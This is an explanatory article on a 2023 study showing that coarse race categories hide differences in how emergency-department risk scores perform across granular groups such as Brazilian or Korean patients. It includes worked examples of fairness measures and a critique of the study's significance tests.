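# Emma Pierson and colleagues on coarse race categories and clinical risk scores

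## What did the study ask, and with what data?

A clinical risk score is a number computed from a patient's data to estimate or rank the risk of a medical outcome, such as death or admission to hospital. Emergency departments use these scores at triage, the first assessment on arrival, to find the patients who most urgently need attention. Researchers usually audit a score for fairness by comparing its performance across White, Black, Asian and Hispanic/Latino patients. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) asked whether a score that performs equally well for Asian and White patients can still perform poorly for smaller groups within those categories, such as Korean patients, or Brazilian patients, whom US Census guidelines class as White. They studied 418,000 visits to one Boston emergency department and found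 that it can.

Rajiv Movva of Cornell Tech and Divya Shanmugam of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) share first authorship of the paper. Their co-authors are Kaihua Hou of the University of California, Berkeley, Priya Pathak of Columbia University Medical Center, John Guttag of MIT, and Nikhil Garg and Emma Pierson of Cornell Tech. Movva presented it in August 2023 at the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference. *Using broad race categories in medicine hides true health risks*, a Cornell news release (Waldron, 2023), quotes Pierson, the senior author, as saying that the errors of a score that performs unequally "may have a bigger impact on some groups than on others". Scores can influence what care a patient receives, so a group for which a score works badly may systematically go without care.

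Pierson develops data science and machine learning methods for studying inequality and healthcare. She has since moved to the University of California, Berkeley, where she is an assistant professor of computer science and Zhang Family Endowed professor, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Emma Pierson* profile. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a research fellowship she holds, Pierson says her interest in equity comes more from statistics than from ideology, because race, age, gender and socioeconomic status produce big signals in data. Her earlier work includes an analysis of 100 million police stops that found evidence of discrimination.

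### Coarse and granular race groups

A coarse race group is a broad category such as Asian, and a granular race group is a more specific group within it, such as Chinese or Indian. Most research on racial disparities in US healthcare relies on the coarse Census categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino, Hawaiian/Pacific Islander and Native American. Health records are often equally coarse, so an Indian patient and a Chinese patient both appear as "Asian", and in many records even the coarse category is wrong or missing. This grouping can hide medically important differences, such as diabetes being nearly twice as common in Indian patients as in Chinese patients. Widely used datasets for medical machine learning have lacked granular groups, which made it hard to test whether risk scores also behave differently for Indian and Chinese patients.

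Movva and colleagues regard race as a social construct that maps imperfectly onto biological concepts such as genetic ancestry, so a difference between Russian and Brazilian patients in their data is not evidence of a biological difference. They expect such differences to have many causes, including the social determinants of health (the conditions in which people live and work). They also acknowledge that they use "race" loosely, since some of their groups are countries of origin or ethnicities. Hispanic/Latino is officially an ethnicity in the United States and can overlap with any race. The Boston data have one field for race and none for ethnicity, so the study treats Hispanic/Latino as a fourth coarse group alongside White, Black and Asian.

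### The emergency department data

The visits come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a free research database from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an academic hospital in Boston. It covers about 425,000 visits between 2011 and 2019, with patients' identities removed and dates shifted (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV-ED*, 2023). The database did not include race until version 2.0, in May 2022. Movva and colleagues dropped roughly 7,000 visits that were by patients under 18 or had no recorded triage severity, which left 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients.

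Race in the database is self-reported, mostly at hospital registration. A patient could choose "Asian" or something more specific, such as "Asian - Chinese". According to *The edstays table* in MIMIC's documentation, the database had 33 race categories as of version 2.1, after its curators merged very small groups into broader ones. Most of the specific labels already began with a coarse label, and Movva and colleagues kept that grouping. The two exceptions were Portuguese, which they placed under White, and South American, which they placed under Hispanic/Latino, both following Census guidelines. They note that some scholars dispute classifying Brazilian and Portuguese Americans as White and not Hispanic.

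The result is 26 granular groups of very uneven size:

| Coarse group | Granular groups, with number of patients |
|---|---|
| Asian | Chinese 4,027; Indian 859; Southeast Asian 828; Korean 500; coarse label only 4,997 |
| Black | Cape Verdean 2,677; African 2,349; Caribbean 1,574; coarse label only 25,496 |
| White | Other European 4,221; Russian 2,041; Brazilian 820; Eastern European 611; Portuguese 586; coarse label only 117,403 |
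| Hispanic/Latino | Puerto Rican 4,169; Dominican 3,060; Guatemalan 991; Mexican 671; Salvadoran 633; Colombian 595; South American 496; Honduran 357; Central American 306; Cuban 250; coarse label only 2,019 |

These groups total about 390,000 visits and 183,000 patients. The comparisons exclude the remaining 28,000 or so visits, which fall outside the four coarse groups.

Four of the 26 groups consist of patients who gave only a coarse label. The study counts each of these as a granular group, so "Asian" with no further detail is listed alongside Chinese and Korean. These patients account for 92% of White visits, 83% of Black visits, 39% of Asian visits and 9% of Hispanic/Latino visits. Movva and colleagues present these figures as shares of patients, but the counts in their table show that they are shares of visits. Counted by patient, the shares are 93%, 79%, 45% and 15%. The two sets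 of shares differ because some groups visited more often than others. Puerto Rican patients averaged 3.3 visits, for example, while Hispanic/Latino patients who gave no further detail averaged 1.5.

It is unknown why some patients gave only a coarse label. Some may not identify with any more specific group, some may not have found theirs on the form, and some may not have known that they could give one. Pierson and colleagues suspect that the reason differs between coarse groups.

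An average over a coarse group can hide a score's failure in a small subgroup. Brazilian patients made 1,466 of the roughly 244,000 visits by White patients, or 0.6%. Suppose a score fails to flag 40% of the Brazilian patients who are later hospitalized, but only 20% of the other White patients who are. If both groups are hospitalized about equally often, the miss rate for all White patients is still only about 20.1%, so an audit of coarse groups would not reveal the problem.

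### Three outcomes and five scores

For each visit the study considers three outcomes:

- **Hospitalisation**, which follows about 45% of visits. A prediction at triage helps a hospital to plan its beds.
- **A critical outcome**, meaning death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, at about 6% of visits. The prediction again happens at triage, when staff can still move the patient up the queue.
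- **A revisit**, meaning a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of discharge, at about 3% of visits. Here the prediction happens at discharge. A quick return may be a sign of inadequate care, though the use of revisit rates to judge hospitals is controversial.

Two of the five scores, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score (CART), already existed. Both are simple weighted sums of vital signs and age, designed to identify the patients at greatest risk. Movva and colleagues also computed several alternative scores, found that each correlated strongly with NEWS or CART, and kept only those two. They were interested in NEWS and CART partly because the developers of such scores may have used unrepresentative samples of patients.

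Pierson and colleagues trained the other three scores themselves, one for each outcome. Each is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each patient feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The 64 features include age and sex, recent visits and hospital stays, vital signs, pain, the severity level that a nurse assigns at triage, common complaints such as chest pain, and many existing illnesses. Race is not included, so two patients with identical features get the same prediction whatever their group. The model assumes that a given feature carries the same risk in every group. More complex models did not predict these outcomes significantly better.

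Pierson and colleagues trained the models on 30% of the data and tested them on the other 70%. Machine learning studies more often use the larger share for training, but these models needed no more than 30% to reach their best performance, and a larger test set includes more patients from small groups. The researchers split the data by patient rather than by visit, so that no model was tested on a patient whose other visits were in its training data.

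### Measures of performance

A score can do well by one measure and badly by another, and except in special cases, no score can equalise all the common measures across groups at once. The measure that matters depends on the decision the score is meant to inform. Movva and colleagues therefore report four main measures and a fifth in an appendix. An invented example with six patients shows how each works.

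| Patient | Predicted risk of hospitalisation | Hospitalised? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.7 | no |
| C | 0.4 | yes |
| D | 0.3 | no |
| E | 0.2 | no |
| F | 0.1 | no |

The outcome rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, is two in six, or 33%.

Suppose the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk above 0.5, which means patients A and B. The **false positive rate** is the share of patients without the outcome whom the score flags. It flagged one of the four patients who stayed out of hospital, B, so the rate is 25%. The **false negative rate** is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score misses. It missed one of the two hospitalised patients, C, so the rate is 50%. Both rates depend on the threshold. For example, the score would miss nobody at a threshold of 0.35. The study took its thresholds from an earlier benchmark built on the same database.

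**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it. In the example, two patients were hospitalised and four were not, which makes eight pairs. The score orders every pair correctly except one, in which C ranks below B, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

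**AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, also summarizes performance over all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flags. At a threshold that flags only A, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. At a lower threshold that also flags B and C, recall rises to 1, but precision falls to 2/3 because B does not have the outcome. Averaging the two precisions, a common way to compute the area, gives about 0.83.

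A random score has an AUPRC equal to the outcome rate, here 0.33. In the Boston data this baseline is about 0.45 for hospitalisation and 0.03 for revisits. A group that is hospitalised more often will therefore tend to have a higher AUPRC, even if the score ranks its members no better. This makes a gap in AUPRC between two groups harder to interpret than a gap in AUROC, which does not depend on the outcome rate in this way.

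AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the patients. Halve every prediction in the table and both stay the same, although A's predicted risk is now 0.45 and the hospital, with its threshold of 0.5, flags nobody. **Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur: among patients with a predicted risk of 0.8, about 80% should go into hospital. To measure it, Movva and colleagues sort patients by predicted risk into ten bins of equal size. In each bin they take the gap between the average prediction and the actual outcome rate, ignoring its sign, and then they average the ten gaps:

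calibration error = (1/10) × Σ |average predicted risk in bin *m* − outcome rate in bin *m*|, for *m* = 1 to 10

Six patients are too few for ten bins, so this example uses two. In the upper bin (A, B and C), the average prediction is 0.67 and two of the three patients went into hospital, so the gap is zero. In the lower bin (D, E and F), the average prediction is 0.2 and none of the three did, so the gap is 0.2. The calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.1, or ten percentage points. Pierson and colleagues compute it only for the three regressions, because NEWS and CART give points rather than probabilities.

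## Where did the scores perform differently, and why?

Movva and colleagues found granular groups with unusual results in all four coarse groups, for all three outcomes and by every measure. For the three machine-learned scores, they examined 48 combinations of outcome, measure and coarse group. In 34 of them, at least one granular group differed from its coarse group by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Each cell below gives the number of coarse groups, out of four, that contain such a granular group.

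| Outcome | AUPRC | AUROC | False positive rate | False negative rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisation | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 of 16 |
| Critical outcome | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 of 16 |
| Revisit | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 of 16 |
| Total | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 34 of 48 |

Brazilian patients are the clearest case, with a significantly lower AUPRC than White patients as a whole for all three outcomes. For hospitalisation, AUPRC is also lower for South American, Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic/Latino patients overall, and higher for Salvadoran patients. Waldron also lists Russian, African, Caribbean, Cape Verdean, Korean and Southeast Asian patients as groups whose results often differed from the average of their coarse group.

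The two existing scores, NEWS and CART, predict the outcomes less well overall and also perform unevenly. By the same count, 22 of 48 combinations are significant for NEWS and 32 for CART. For revisits, 7 of 16 combinations are significant for NEWS and 10 of 16 for CART, although Movva and colleagues write that these scores show few disparities for revisits because they predict them very poorly for everyone. Nearly all of the significant revisit results concern AUPRC or the false positive rate, which can differ between groups even when a score doesn't predict the outcome. CART gives points for age, for example, so it flags more people in an older group whether or not its flags predict a revisit.

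A more complex model did not remove the differences. With XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, 28 of 48 combinations were significant, down from 34. Most of that drop came from the critical outcome, where the number fell from nine to four.

Calibration also varies within coarse groups. Across all patients, the regressions' calibration error is 2.5 percentage points for hospitalisation and under 0.3 points for the other two outcomes, which are much rarer. Most coarse groups have similar errors. But in 8 of the 12 combinations of outcome and coarse group, at least one granular group's calibration error differs significantly from that of its coarse group. The measure is unsigned, so it cannot be used to tell whether predictions for an outlying group are too high or too low.

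### Variation within and between coarse groups

A difference can be statistically significant and still be small. To judge the size of the hidden differences, Movva and colleagues compared them with the differences that an ordinary fairness audit would find. Between-group variation is the standard deviation of a performance measure across the four coarse groups. For within-group variation, they took the standard deviation across the granular groups inside each coarse group and averaged the four results:

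within-group variation = (1/4) × (SD among White groups + SD among Black groups + SD among Asian groups + SD among Hispanic/Latino groups)

Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.80, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.83 in the four coarse groups. The standard deviation of these four values is about 0.01. If the standard deviations within the groups are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, within-group variation is 0.02, about twice the variation between groups.

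In the Boston data, the scores' performance varied more within coarse racial groups than between them in 9 of the 12 comparisons (three outcomes by four measures), and in some the within-group variation was more than twice as large. Estimates for the granular groups are noisier because those groups are smaller, which could inflate the within-group figure. The researchers therefore cut the coarse groups to about 15% of their size, making them as small on average as the granular ones. Within-group variation was still larger in the same nine comparisons.

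These averages weight every group equally, so the 774 visits by Korean patients count as much as the 224,969 visits by patients who gave only "White" as their race. The comparison therefore shows how much performance differs among groups, but is less informative about how many patients a coarse average describes inaccurately. Most White patients belong to the one large group that largely determines the White average.

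### Group size

Movva and colleagues tested whether the scores performed worse for some groups mainly because those groups supplied few training examples. If so, performance should improve with group size. They used rank correlations, which measure how similarly two quantities order the groups. Group size did not correlate significantly with any of the four measures for hospitalisation or the critical outcome. For revisits, it correlated with AUPRC and the false positive rate.

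Size alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it may still matter in combination with other causes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that if group membership adds no information about risk, a model trained on enough white men would work for everyone. Representative data matter most when the same features carry different risks in different groups. More than half of the Boston visits were by patients who gave only "White", so these patients most influence the regressions' weights. A small group may lose a lot from this if its illnesses carry different risks, but otherwise loses little, and a simple correlation with size can miss this pattern.

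### Outcome rates

Outcome rates vary widely among the granular groups, and Brazilian, Korean and Southeast Asian patients are again outliers. Across the 26 groups, the outcome rate correlates significantly with AUPRC, the false positive rate and the false negative rate (absolute rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.88), but not with AUROC.

For AUPRC, part of this link is built into the measure. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a pair of formulas that make the difference from AUROC plain:

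AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − outcome rate) × average of [FPR(*t*) / share of all patients flagged at *t*]

FPR(*t*) is the false positive rate at threshold *t*, and both averages run over the scores of the patients who have the outcome. In the earlier example of six patients, the two who were hospitalized scored 0.9 and 0.4. The false positive rate is 0 at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.4, it is 1/4 and the score flags half the patients. AUROC is then 1 − 1/8, or 0.875, and AUPRC is 1 − (2/3) × (1/4), or 0.83, as before.

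If we add an identical twin for each of the four patients who stayed out of hospital, the outcome rate falls from 33% to 20%. The false positive rates and AUROC stay the same, but AUPRC falls to 0.75, even though the score ranks patients just as well as before. AUPRC could therefore be low for Brazilian patients partly because fewer of them have the outcomes. Outcome rates also complicate the comparison with NEWS. The granular groups rank in much the same order by AUPRC under NEWS as under the regressions, with correlations of 0.93 for hospitalisation and 0.89 for the critical outcome, but differences in outcome rates would push any two scores towards a similar ranking.

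False positive and false negative rates also depend on how risk is distributed in a group, even when every predicted risk is correct. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, and every patient's risk is either 0.2 or 0.8. The score gives each patient's exact risk, and the hospital flags everyone above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at risk 0.2 (not flagged) | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, later in hospital | 10 | 16 |
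| Patients at risk 0.8 (flagged) | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, later in hospital | 40 | 16 |
| Outcome rate | 50% | 32% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 = 6% |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it misses half of the group B patients who are hospitalized and only a fifth of those in group A. If ties count as half, AUROC is 0.80 in group A and 0.72 in group B. So even AUROC, which has no built-in link to the outcome rate, can vary among groups without any error in the predicted risks.

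Movva and colleagues write that the model "ends up under-predicting" risk for Brazilian patients because they are hospitalized less often than White patients as a whole, and that this causes more false negatives and fewer false positives. But Group B has the same pattern of errors even though the score does not underestimate its risk.

The pattern can occur even when a score overestimates risk. If group B's predictions stay the same but only 10% of the patients at 0.2 and 60% of those at 0.8 are hospitalized, the average prediction is 32% and the true rate is 20%. The false negative rate is 8/20, or 40%, and the false positive rate is 8/80, or 10%. Group B still has a higher false negative rate and a lower false positive rate than group A.

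A score is more likely to overestimate than underestimate risk for a group that has a lower outcome rate than others with the same features. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Among people with a score of seven, less than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men, so a score that ignores sex overstates the risk for women. The regression will likewise overstate Brazilian patients' risk if they go into hospital less often than other White patients with the same age, vital signs and illnesses, but its predictions may be accurate if they go less often only because they are younger or healthier. It would underestimate their risk, in the usual sense, only if they went into hospital more often than their features suggest. Subtracting Brazilian patients' actual hospitalisation rate from their average prediction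 would show which of these is true, but the study reports calibration errors without their sign.

Researchers disagree about what a gap in error rates means for fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such gaps reflect the distribution of risk more than the quality of decisions. To miss fewer patients in group B, the hospital would have to flag those with a risk of 0.2 while leaving group A patients at the same risk unflagged. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues had earlier studied this conflict in decisions to detain or release defendants before trial, in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). They showed that the best rule with equal false positive rates generally needs a different risk threshold for each race group, whereas the best rule without that constraint uses one threshold for all.

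A well-calibrated score can still serve a group badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges loan applicants only by their neighbourhood. The bank's risk estimates can be calibrated for every race group even though it denies loans to creditworthy people because it ignores income and credit history. In group B, the score assigns a risk of 0.2 to 16 patients who need a bed and 64 who do not. If another feature could separate them, the score is failing these patients even if it is calibrated.

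### Patients' conditions

Granular groups also differ in the illnesses that patients bring to the emergency department. Movva and colleagues compared how common each of 5,755 diagnosis codes, and each of 31 broader categories of illness, was in a granular group and in the rest of its coarse group. Hypothyroidism was about three times as common in Indian patients as in other Asian patients. Among the other significant differences:

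- Kidney failure was about twice as common in Chinese patients as in other Asian patients.
- A diagnosis of alcohol abuse was 3.5 times as common in Korean patients as in other Asian patients.
- Hepatitis C was about three times as common in Puerto Rican patients as in other Hispanic/Latino patients.
- Congestive heart failure was 2.7 times as common in Russian patients as in other White patients.

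Several of these differences agree with earlier medical research.

Among Black patients, those who gave only the coarse label had more illnesses than Cape Verdean, African and Caribbean patients. Obesity and chronic lung disease, for example, were about twice as common. A possible explanation is the "healthy immigrant effect", the observation that immigrants are often healthier than people of a similar background born in the United States. This explanation assumes that patients who chose a more specific label are more likely to be immigrants, but the study did not compare patients by country of birth.

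Groups A and B above are an example of covariate shift, where the mix of features differs between groups but patients with the same features have the same risk. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that under covariate shift the best possible model is calibrated for every group, even if it ignores group membership, but may not perform equally well for all of them. More data would not close such a gap in performance. The calibration outliers in the Boston data therefore suggest another cause as well, such as a model that fits the data poorly or features that carry different risks in different groups.

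### The link between features and outcomes

The scores assume that a feature carries the same risk in every group. To test this, Movva and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions within each coarse group. The first includes the features and the patient's granular group, so baseline risk can differ between, say, Korean and Chinese patients, but a fast heart rate adds the same amount for both. The second also includes interaction terms (products of each feature with each granular group), so a fast heart rate can count for more in one group than in the other.

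The regression with more terms always fits at least as well, so the question is whether it fits better than the extra terms alone would explain. A likelihood ratio test answers this. The likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the outcomes that actually occurred, and the test statistic is

2 × (log-likelihood with interactions − log-likelihood without interactions)

If features carried the same risks in all granular groups, this number would tend to be about as large as the number of extra terms. It was significantly larger in 11 of the 12 combinations of outcome and coarse group, all except revisits by Asian patients (*p* = 0.13).

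Movva and colleagues then added the interactions for 30 of the most predictive features, one feature at a time. For the critical outcome, the weights of two features varied significantly among White groups, seven among Black groups, eight among Hispanic/Latino groups and nine among Asian groups. White groups showed the fewest differences even though White patients are by far the largest coarse group, which makes differences easier to detect.

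One of these features is triage acuity, the nurse's severity rating from 1 to 5. Its weight varied significantly within the White, Black and Asian groups. If nurses assigned acuity consistently by patients' risk of getting worse, a given level should predict death or intensive care equally well in every group. The researchers suggest that the scale may be better tailored to some groups than to others, and they cite earlier studies that found triage differences between coarse groups.

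The results for hospitalisation complicate that reading, because the weight of triage acuity did not vary significantly within any coarse group, even though hospitalisation is over seven times as common as the critical outcome and so gives the test far more cases. If nurses generally misjudged certain groups, the weight would probably have varied for both outcomes. The variation may instead be specific to the most severe cases, or reflect differences in how staff decide on transfers to intensive care. For hospitalisation, the weights that varied most widely were those for the numbers of hospital stays and emergency visits in the past year, which differed within the White, Black and Hispanic/Latino groups.

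The study finds differences in outcome rates, in patients' conditions and in the link between the two, but it does not measure how much each contributes to any particular gap. Methods for doing so exist, and *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) compares them to a technique economists have long used to explain income gaps, which separates the effect of different characteristics from the effect of different returns on the same characteristics. Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation, which in the Boston data would give more weight to visits that resemble those of Brazilian patients, until the whole sample had the same mix of features as the Brazilian group. If the score did as badly on the reweighted sample as on Brazilian patients, their features would explain the gap. Any remaining difference would point to a different link between features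 and outcomes.

In US Census survey data, Pfohl and colleagues found that such reweighting accounted for much of the difference in model performance between race groups for predicting income, but generally not for predicting who had public health insurance. When features do explain a gap, the method cannot show whether a better model would have narrowed it.

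## How strong is the evidence, and does it hold elsewhere?

The Boston findings depend on distinguishing real differences in performance from chance, which is hardest for the smallest groups. The study's significance tests probably understate the role of chance, though not by enough to overturn the main conclusion. The comparison of variation within coarse groups to variation between them is less secure. Studies of heart-risk equations in California support part of the finding.

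### Significance tests

For the three regressions, Movva and colleagues repeated the random 30/70 split of patients 1,000 times, training new models each time. Each split gives a difference between, say, the AUROC for Korean patients and that for all Asian patients. They divided the mean of the 1,000 differences by their standard deviation to get a z-score. From this they computed a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if no true difference existed.

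Three outcomes, four measures and 26 groups make 312 comparisons. At the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05, about 16 would be significant by chance even if the scores worked equally well for everyone. The researchers therefore multiplied every *p*-value by 312 (a Bonferroni correction), which is meant to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. A difference then needs a z-score of about 3.8 to count as significant, instead of about 2.

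The z-scores are probably too large, however, because any two test sets share about 70% of their patients. Results therefore vary less from split to split than they would between fresh samples of patients. If every test set included all the patients, the choice of test patients would cause no spread at all, even for a very small group.

For a measure that is a simple average, such as the share of patients whom a score misses, the size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose a group has *N* patients and the variance between patients is σ². The mean over many splits is close to the average over all *N* patients, which has a sampling variance of σ²/*N*. The variance across splits is smaller:

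variance across splits = 0.3 × σ²/(0.7*N*) = 0.43 × σ²/*N*

Here σ²/(0.7*N*) is the variance of an average over a new sample of 0.7*N* patients. The factor of 0.3 is the share of patients left out of each test set, and the test sets differ only in which patients they leave out. The standard deviation across splits is therefore about 0.65 of the true sampling error, and the z-scores are about 1.5 times too large.

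Suppose 1,000 patients in a group are hospitalized and the score misses 20% of them, compared with 16% in the coarse group. The true standard error of the 20% is 1.26 percentage points, but the standard deviation across splits is only 0.83. Using that standard deviation, the four-point gap has a z-score of 4.8 and a corrected p-value of about 0.0004. With the true standard error, the z-score is 3.2 and the corrected p-value is about 0.5, far from significant.

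Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derive a correction for this kind of overlap. They multiply the variance across *J* splits by

1/*J* + (size of test set / size of training set)

With 1,000 splits and a 70% test share, this is 0.001 + 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Its square root is 1.53, which agrees with the calculation above. The correction assumes that a model's performance on a given patient doesn't depend on which patients it was trained on. That is nearly true in Boston, where models trained on 30% and 80% of the data gave almost the same predictions. The correction is still an approximation, especially for AUROC and AUPRC, which are not simple averages. Mackey (2021), in *CV Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, points out that Nadeau and Bengio's test isn't guaranteed to be correct.

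The direction of the error depends on the split. With the more usual 80% for training and 20% for testing, the same formula gives z-scores half as large as they should be. Movva and colleagues' large test set helps with small groups but also makes the z-scores too large. A t-test on repeated random splits, which Dietterich (1998) warned against, would have been much worse, because it treats the splits as independent and can make almost any difference significant if there are enough of them. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing by the standard deviation across splits, which does not shrink as the number of splits grows.

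If the z-scores are divided by 1.5, at least seven of the 34 significant combinations would lose their significance. These seven have corrected p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, which correspond to z-scores between about 3.8 and 4.7. Five of them concern the critical outcome, where the number of significant combinations would fall from nine to at most four. The other 27 have z-scores above 4.7 and would need about 5.8 to remain significant. The paper gives only levels of significance for these, so the number that would remain significant is unknown.

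Some scores almost certainly perform differently for some granular groups, but a result for one particular group may be a false positive. If the z-scores are 1.5 times too large, the effective threshold is about 2.5 instead of 3.8. About four of the 312 comparisons would then pass it by chance, but at least 34 passed.

NEWS and CART need no training, so for them the researchers used a bootstrap. They built 1,000 new datasets of the same size as the original by drawing records from it at random, putting each one back before the next draw. The spread of results across these datasets estimates sampling error well if the records are independent. But the researchers seem to have drawn visits rather than patients. One patient had made 112 emergency visits within a year, and visits by the same person tend to be alike.

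Suppose every patient in a group made 3.3 visits, the average for Puerto Rican patients, and the score's errors on any two visits by the same patient had a correlation of 0.3. The true variance would then be 1.69 times the bootstrap estimate (1 + 2.3 × 0.3), and the z-scores would be 1.3 times too large. The random splits avoid this problem because they keep all of a patient's visits together.

The likelihood ratio tests, which found that features carry different risks in different groups, also assume independent records. For Hispanic/Latino patients, the larger regression adds 640 weights (64 features for each of ten groups), but these patients had only about 1,050 revisits if they returned at the average rate. With so few revisits per weight, the test tends to give p-values that are too small. Most of the reported values are so tiny that the general conclusion probably holds, but they aren't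 reliable as exact probabilities.

### Noise in small groups

Small sample sizes are a separate problem for the claim that performance varies more within coarse groups than between them. Cuban patients made 779 visits. At a revisit rate of 3%, that is about 23 returns to the emergency department, and a typical test set contains about 16 of them. If a score truly misses half of returning patients, its measured false negative rate for Cuban patients has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Errors of this size make small groups look different even when the score works equally well for all of them.

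Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this happens with every common summary of differences between groups. For the variance they give an exact formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

The second term is never negative, so the measured figure is too high on average. The term is largest when some groups are small, which can make one way of dividing people look more unequal than another when it isn't. Comparing 26 granular groups with four coarse ones carries this risk.

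Movva and colleagues reran the analysis with the coarse groups cut to about 15% of their size, but this only partly solves the problem. The cut gives coarse and granular groups the same average size, but sampling variance depends on the average of 1/size, which depends mostly on the smallest groups. After the cut, the coarse groups still have between about 2,700 and 37,000 visits each, while 14 of the 26 granular groups have fewer than 2,700.

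The table shows how much false negative rates would vary by chance alone if a score had a 50% chance of missing each patient with the outcome, in every group. The figures are approximate standard deviations in percentage points, calculated from the study's group sizes and average outcome rates.

| Variation from chance alone | Revisit | Hospitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Within coarse groups | 7.2 | 1.9 |
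| Between coarse groups, full size | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Between coarse groups, cut to 0.15 of their size | 4.4 | 1.1 |

The rerun removes about half of the false gap. Within-group variation would still come out about 1.6 times as large as between-group variation if the score worked equally well for everyone, so the rerun can't establish that the true variation is larger within coarse groups. The hospitalisation results are much less noisy to begin with, so a large measured difference is better evidence for hospitalisation than for revisits.

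Lum and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the average sampling variance and subtract it. A bootstrap needs a second subtraction because resampling adds more noise. In simulations of 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never included the true value of zero, while the doubly corrected intervals included it 99.7% of the time. In a real income dataset, a model's true positive rate seemed to differ significantly by race and by age, but after the correction both intervals for the variation included zero. The Boston data and code are available to researchers, who could apply the same correction to the 2023 comparison.

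### One hospital and one grouping

Movva and colleagues list three limits of their study. The first is that all the patients came to one emergency department in Boston, so the results for Korean patients, for example, may not hold in Los Angeles. The researchers think a study of several hospitals might find larger differences, since algorithms also perform differently from one hospital to another. A single hospital's records also miss revisits to other hospitals, so a patient who returns elsewhere appears not to have returned at all. If some groups go elsewhere more often, this will affect how well the score appears to perform for them.

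The second limit is that all three outcomes are from emergency care. Differences in illnesses and outcome rates suggest that other scores might also perform unevenly, but how much, and in which direction, would depend on the outcome.

The third is how granular groups were assigned to coarse ones. The researchers argue that performance varies so widely that any grouping would probably hide differences. This is plausible for the general finding, but results for single groups can depend on the grouping. For example, Brazilian patients are outliers compared with White patients. If they were counted as Hispanic/Latino instead, as some scholars prefer, the White average would hardly change, but Brazilian patients would be compared with a different average, and the gap could be larger or smaller.

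Missing labels are another source of doubt, because most White and Black patients gave only a coarse race. The researchers checked whether the share of patients with a specific label varied with the year, the means of arrival, insurance or how the visit ended, and found no clear pattern. A change in hospital procedure therefore probably doesn't explain the missing labels. But patients who gave a specific label may still differ from those who didn't in other ways, such as language or country of birth.

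### Heart-risk equations

At least one earlier study had tested how a clinical risk score performs across granular groups, although Movva and colleagues write that there had been "no studies" of this. Rodriguez, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction in Disaggregated Asian and Hispanic Subgroups*, tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, which doctors use to estimate the risk of a first heart attack or stroke and decide who should take statins. The developers of the equations had used data only from White and African American people. Rodriguez and colleagues applied them to 231,622 patients in northern California and compared the predicted with the observed number of events as a ratio, where 1 means that the two agree.

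| Group | Events | Predicted-to-observed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Asian, all | 494 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 166 | 1.9 |
| Japanese | 41 | 1.8 |
| Korean | 13 | 1.6 |
| Filipino | 72 | 1.5 |
| Asian Indian | 123 | 1.3 |
| Vietnamese | 26 | 0.9 |
| Hispanic, all | 262 | 1.2 |
| Mexican | 115 | 1.3 |
| Puerto Rican | 7 | 1.1 |

The equations predicted nearly twice the observed risk for Chinese patients but were about right for Vietnamese patients, whose predicted and observed risks did not differ significantly. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between these two groups, even though there were only 26 events among Vietnamese patients. The results for Korean and Puerto Rican patients are much less certain. Follow-up averaged only 3.9 years, and the researchers inferred the race or ethnicity of 17% of patients, partly from their names.

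The 2023 study therefore had precedents, but it extended the question to emergency care, to granular groups of White and Black patients, and to false positive and false negative rates. It also tested machine-learned scores. Ward, Sarraju and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning and atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk prediction in a multi-ethnic population*, had trained such models for heart risk on 262,923 patients, but reported results for Asian and Hispanic patients only as whole groups, which they acknowledged might mask differences.

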